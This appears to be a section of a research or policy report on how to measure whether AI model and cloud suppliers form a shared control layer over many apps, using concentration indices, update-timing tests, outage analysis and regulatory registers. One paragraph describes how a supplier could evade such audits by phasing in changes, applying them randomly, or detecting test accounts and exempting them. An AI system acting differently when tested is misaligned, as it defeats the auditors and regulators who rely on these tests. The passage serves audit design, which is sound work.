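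3. The rival wins if this is less than half, so the owner can defeat any candidate for whom *s* is below 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − *a*)).
4. With honest news, a candidate at that limit would have won by a margin of 2*s* − 1, which works out at *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

That margin is the index, with a maximum of 1:

power = the smaller of 1 and *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

An owner with 10% of attention has an index of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, and could overturn an honest lead of up to 11 percentage points. An owner with half of all attention has an index of 1 and could decide any election.

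| How the ten apps are grouped | Largest attention share | HHI | Largest power index |
|---|---|---|---|
| By owner | 10% | 1,000 | 0.11 |
| By model supplier | 70% | 5,400 | 1 |
| By model supplier, if B resells A's model | 90% | 8,200 | 1 |

Before the grouping, no owner could overturn a lead of more than 11 points. After it, A could decide every election, B could overturn a lead of 25 points, and C's index remained 0.11.

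These figures overstate the suppliers' power because Prat's formula assumes that an owner decides everything its outlets publish, while a model supplier may affect only some posts and answers. A rough correction, which is not part of Prat's method, is to multiply a supplier's attention share by the fraction of content its model shapes. If A's model shapes 30% of what people see in the seven apps, A's effective attention share is 21% (0.7 × 0.3) and its index is 0.27. For the index to reach 1, the model would have to shape about 71% of what they see.

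Prat also intends the index as an upper bound. He assumes that voters don't suspect bias or abandon a biased source, and that the owner doesn't mind losing money. Using US survey data, he found that News Corp, the owner of Fox News, could in theory overturn a lead of 22 points, enough to swing almost any US presidential election. When he instead used measured effects of real news outlets on votes, he estimated a 9% chance of News Corp swinging one. That is still a lot of power in a media industry that looks unconcentrated, with HHIs of 545 for radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers.

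Prat's approach could cover suppliers without much new theory. He notes that researchers can treat owners who act together as a single owner, but he thinks deciding which owners are like-minded is too subjective. A supply contract is more objective evidence, although it shows only that the supplier might be able to influence several services at once.

Kennedy and Prat (2019) calculated the index for several countries from surveys that asked people which news sources they followed. Someone would have to add the supplier behind each source, and companies can keep the supplier's identity secret even if they can't influence the survey. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* proposes using attention shares to review media mergers. Regulators could also use them when a large service changes its model supplier.

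A single score combining the layers would need a good reason for its weights. In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission used a diversity index that gave each type of media a weight, such as 33.8% for broadcast television and 20.2% for newspapers, and treated all outlets of the same type as equal. Prat recounts that an appeals court struck the index down for "irrational assumptions and inconsistencies". A score that gave, for example, 40% to models and 30% to cloud companies would be open to the same objection.

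### Do the services change together?

The ten apps form 45 pairs, 22 of which share a supplier. A researcher could submit 1,000 posts that several reviewers have judged harmless, then count how many posts both apps in each pair hide. Suppose the average is 30 for pairs that share a supplier and 10 for the other pairs.

The comparison between pairs allows for a common law or a common fact, because a post that breaks the law should disappear whether or not the apps share a supplier. The extra 20 posts could still have an innocent explanation, since cautious owners may prefer supplier A. Following an app that moves from supplier B to A would help settle this. If the app starts hiding the posts that A's other customers hide, the cause is probably the model.

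Mistakes can be easier to interpret than correct answers, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If the caterer asks all ten apps what a street-trading permit costs and several give the same wrong fee, they may share a faulty model, or they may all have read an outdated council web page. The web page is the likelier cause if the apps that use B and C give that fee too. The baseline for this test should be the overlap in mistakes between unrelated suppliers, since even models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict.

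Timing provides stronger evidence of a supplier's influence. A researcher could submit the same test posts every day and record when each app's decisions change. Suppose each app, for its own reasons, changes noticeably in about one in ten three-day periods. The chance that all seven of A's customers would independently change in the three days after an update is then one in ten million (0.1⁷).

That calculation is too simple, because the apps' decisions aren't independent. A new law, an election or a terrorist attack could make all seven change at once. The researcher therefore needs to compare them with apps that face the same events but don't get the update, such as the customers of B and C and any customers of A that have kept the old version. The researcher should also choose the three-day window in advance, because trying different windows will eventually turn up a coincidence that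 looks like evidence.

Suppose the test posts criticise a tax. After A's update, A's customers hide 9% of them, up from 4%, while the comparison apps hide 5%, also up from 4%. News or a new law can account for about one percentage point of the increase among A's customers, and the update for the other four. The researcher could then submit the same posts rewritten to support the tax. If A's customers hide those more often too, the model has probably become stricter about tone, but if they hide only the criticism more often, it has become biased in favour of the tax.

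A small slant would be harder to detect. For example, an update might hide one more harmless post in every 200, raising the share hidden from 2% to 2.5%. A researcher who tested different posts before and after the update would need about 14,000 each time for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Testing the same posts both times would take far fewer. If each version of the model always gives the same post the same score, 600 harmless posts would give a 95% chance of catching at least one that the update newly hides.

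A supplier that wanted to evade these tests could introduce a change over several months, so that it had no clear start date, or apply it to a random fraction of posts. It could also identify the test accounts and exempt them from the change. Real users who volunteered their posts and results would be harder to single out, but researchers would have less control over what they were testing.

A clear slant may be an accident of training, a decision by the supplier or the result of government pressure. Telling these apart requires internal evidence, such as dated instructions, records of who approved the update, messages from officials or testimony from staff. Without such evidence, the tests can show that platforms depend on the same systems and that their outputs are converging, but not that anyone controls them.

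If A and the apps agreed to a drill, researchers could directly measure how far a change by A would spread, without waiting for someone to abuse that power. An auditor would ask A to make its model attach a harmless label to a nonsense word, then count how many apps displayed the label before any of their staff had approved it. The drill would not show whether an owner or a government could force A to act.

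Financial regulators face a similar problem with trading. They worry that firms with similar models will buy and sell together, but the Financial Stability Board says that direct measures of this, such as stress tests, are not yet available. It suggests counting how many firms use each popular model. It also mentions a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that compared stock trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. The paper found differences in volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices, so investors were evidently using ChatGPT, even though no register listed them as its customers.

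### Outages as accidental experiments

When a shared component has an outage, all its customers lose it at once, usually for reasons unrelated to them. Outages can therefore expose dependence that the companies haven't disclosed.

Amazon's cloud business had an outage of about 14 and a half hours on 19–20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia. Two copies of the program that maintains the service's internet addresses were running at different speeds. The slower copy installed an old list of addresses, and the faster one then deleted that list as out of date, so software could no longer find the database. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but other Amazon systems had fallen behind and took longer to recover.

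During an Amazon cloud outage, the tracking site Downdetector counted problems at more than 2,500 companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Cloud Outage Takes Down Many Online Services Around the World*. People reported trouble with Snapchat, the online broker Robinhood and the McDonald's app. These services have different owners and businesses, so it would have been hard to guess that the same outage would affect them all. By the end of the year, user reports had passed 17 million, according to TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025).

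Some of the dependence crossed borders. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region because Redshift was checking their login details in Northern Virginia. A company that kept all its data in Europe could have been affected. A map of where customers chose to store their data would have missed this dependence, which AWS called a defect.

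The Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025 is more useful for studying control, because the fault was in a model that scores visitors. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the model estimates whether each visitor to a customer's website is a person or a bot. It relies on a file that the company refreshes every few minutes and sends to its whole network. A database change at 11:05 UTC made the file too large, and within half an hour customers' websites were failing. Cloudflare had mostly fixed the problem by 14:30. According to TechRadar, the outage produced 3.3 million user reports.

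Websites that ran on an older version of Cloudflare's software stayed up, but the model gave every visitor a score of zero. Sites with a rule to block bots would have turned away many real people, while sites that didn't use the score in their rules were unaffected. For a few hours, one faulty file could change who was allowed into many separately owned websites without any decision by their owners. Cloudflare doesn't say how many customers had such a rule, a number that would show how widely its scores affect access.

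Coincidence is the main innocent explanation when services fail together. During a Cloudflare outage, the company's status page also went down, and some of its engineers took this as a sign of an attack. The page ran entirely on another company's computers, and its failure turned out to be unrelated.

In the invented country, suppose A goes down for three hours and one of B's customers fails during that time. If an app normally has one hour-long outage a month, the chance that it would overlap with A's is about 1 in 180. The chance that this would happen to at least one of the three apps that don't use A is about 1 in 60. The failure would be a good reason to ask whether B resells A's model, but not proof. A second outage at A would help test this, because the same coincidence is unlikely to happen twice. Cloudflare had outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025, according to ThousandEyes'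 *Cloudflare Outage November 18, 2025* (2025).

Outages also don't reveal some kinds of dependence. An app with a good backup stays up when its supplier fails, even if it follows that supplier's scores the rest of the time. A social network may keep working without its moderation classifier, with more spam as the only sign of the failure. An outage can show that a company could stop many services, but not whether it has the subtler power to change how they treat people.

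### What the registers contain

The EU's financial sector has the best records of technology suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep registers of their contracts for technology services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how EU supervisors combined these registers to identify the suppliers the sector depends on most. They assessed how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers could object before the final decision.

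EU regulators published their first list of critical ICT providers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) on 18 November 2025, the day of Cloudflare's outage. It has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* (2025). *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that some companies missing from the list arguably meet the criteria. It adds that the outage showed how much firms rely on their suppliers' suppliers, which regulators may have to supervise indirectly, through the listed companies' subcontracting.

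The list covers technology suppliers in general, and supervisors will check whether those suppliers manage risk well enough to keep financial services running. A model that ran without faults but gave slightly worse scores to one kind of customer could pass this check. The public can see the list, but only the firms and supervisors have the contracts behind it.

For AI, the Financial Stability Board suggests counting how many critical AI services depend on one supplier or a closely connected group of suppliers. It also suggests tracking what share of AI applications run outside the firm and how many firms buy both a model and the computers that run it from the same company. In the ten-app country, these indicators would quickly reveal A's position.

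But regulators have barely begun to collect them. The board surveyed its members in early 2025 and got 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collect data on AI every year, and none do so more often, although a supplier can update a model in an afternoon. Most surveys leave out the AI suppliers, and regulators usually rely on firms to judge which services are critical. UK firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material, but this figure may be too low because firms have reasons to play down their dependence.

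The EU's AI Act covers the suppliers more directly. Makers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. The summaries could help researchers estimate how much training data rival models share. The Act doesn't require makers to publish a list of customers or a record of every update, so an outsider still couldn't match the ten apps to their suppliers or tell when the models were updated.

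Ecosystem Graphs is an attempt by Stanford University researchers to publicly map how datasets, models and applications depend on one another. It relies mostly on company announcements, so it works well for a famous model with a published paper but badly for a hotel's recruitment software whose vendor won't name its model. A company can stay off the map by not disclosing what it uses.

### The indicators and their warning signs

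These signs suggest a unified control layer only when several appear together. If A has 70% of the market but its customers test every update and can leave within a day, it is a popular supplier with limited control. The warning is much stronger if its customers accept updates unchecked, have no tested alternative, and change together in a direction that none of them chose. The thresholds for the HHI and Prat's index come from their sources, while the other warning signs are matters of judgement.

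| Indicator | What would count as a warning | What is known in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HHI by supplier | Above 1,800, and far higher than the HHI by owner | Rough shares exist for cloud and chips, but there seems to be no figure for models across all industries |
| Prat's index, grouped by supplier | Close to 1, after allowing for how much the model shapes | Prat calculated it for media owners, and there seems to be no published version for AI suppliers |
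| Time and cost of leaving | No tested alternative, or too little capacity for everyone to leave at once | Regulators rarely examine it in depth, according to the Financial Stability Board |
| Parties who must agree to a rule change | One or two can change a rule for most people | Documented for a few companies and for Chinese law, but not across a whole market |
| Same people excluded | More overlap between services that share a supplier, on cases that reviewers judged wrongly decided | One hiring vendor's clients rejected the same people more often than chance, but nobody could check how many deserved it |
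| Same mistakes | More overlap than between unrelated suppliers | Laboratory tests find it, though the amount depends heavily on the baseline |
| Change after an update | Customers change within days, while comparable services don't | Perspective's scores shifted between 2020 and 2023, but nobody seems to have tracked many services day by day |
| Joint failure | Services with no declared link fail together more than once | The 2025 outages proved wide dependence on Amazon and Cloudflare, but not control of what their customers decide |
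| Supplier registers | Many critical services depend on one supplier, or on firms it owns or resells through | The EU has registers for finance, though the contracts are private and subcontractors are hard to trace |
| Orders and approvals | Records show one actor directing a change that services didn't choose | Known mainly from court cases, leaks and companies' own admissions |
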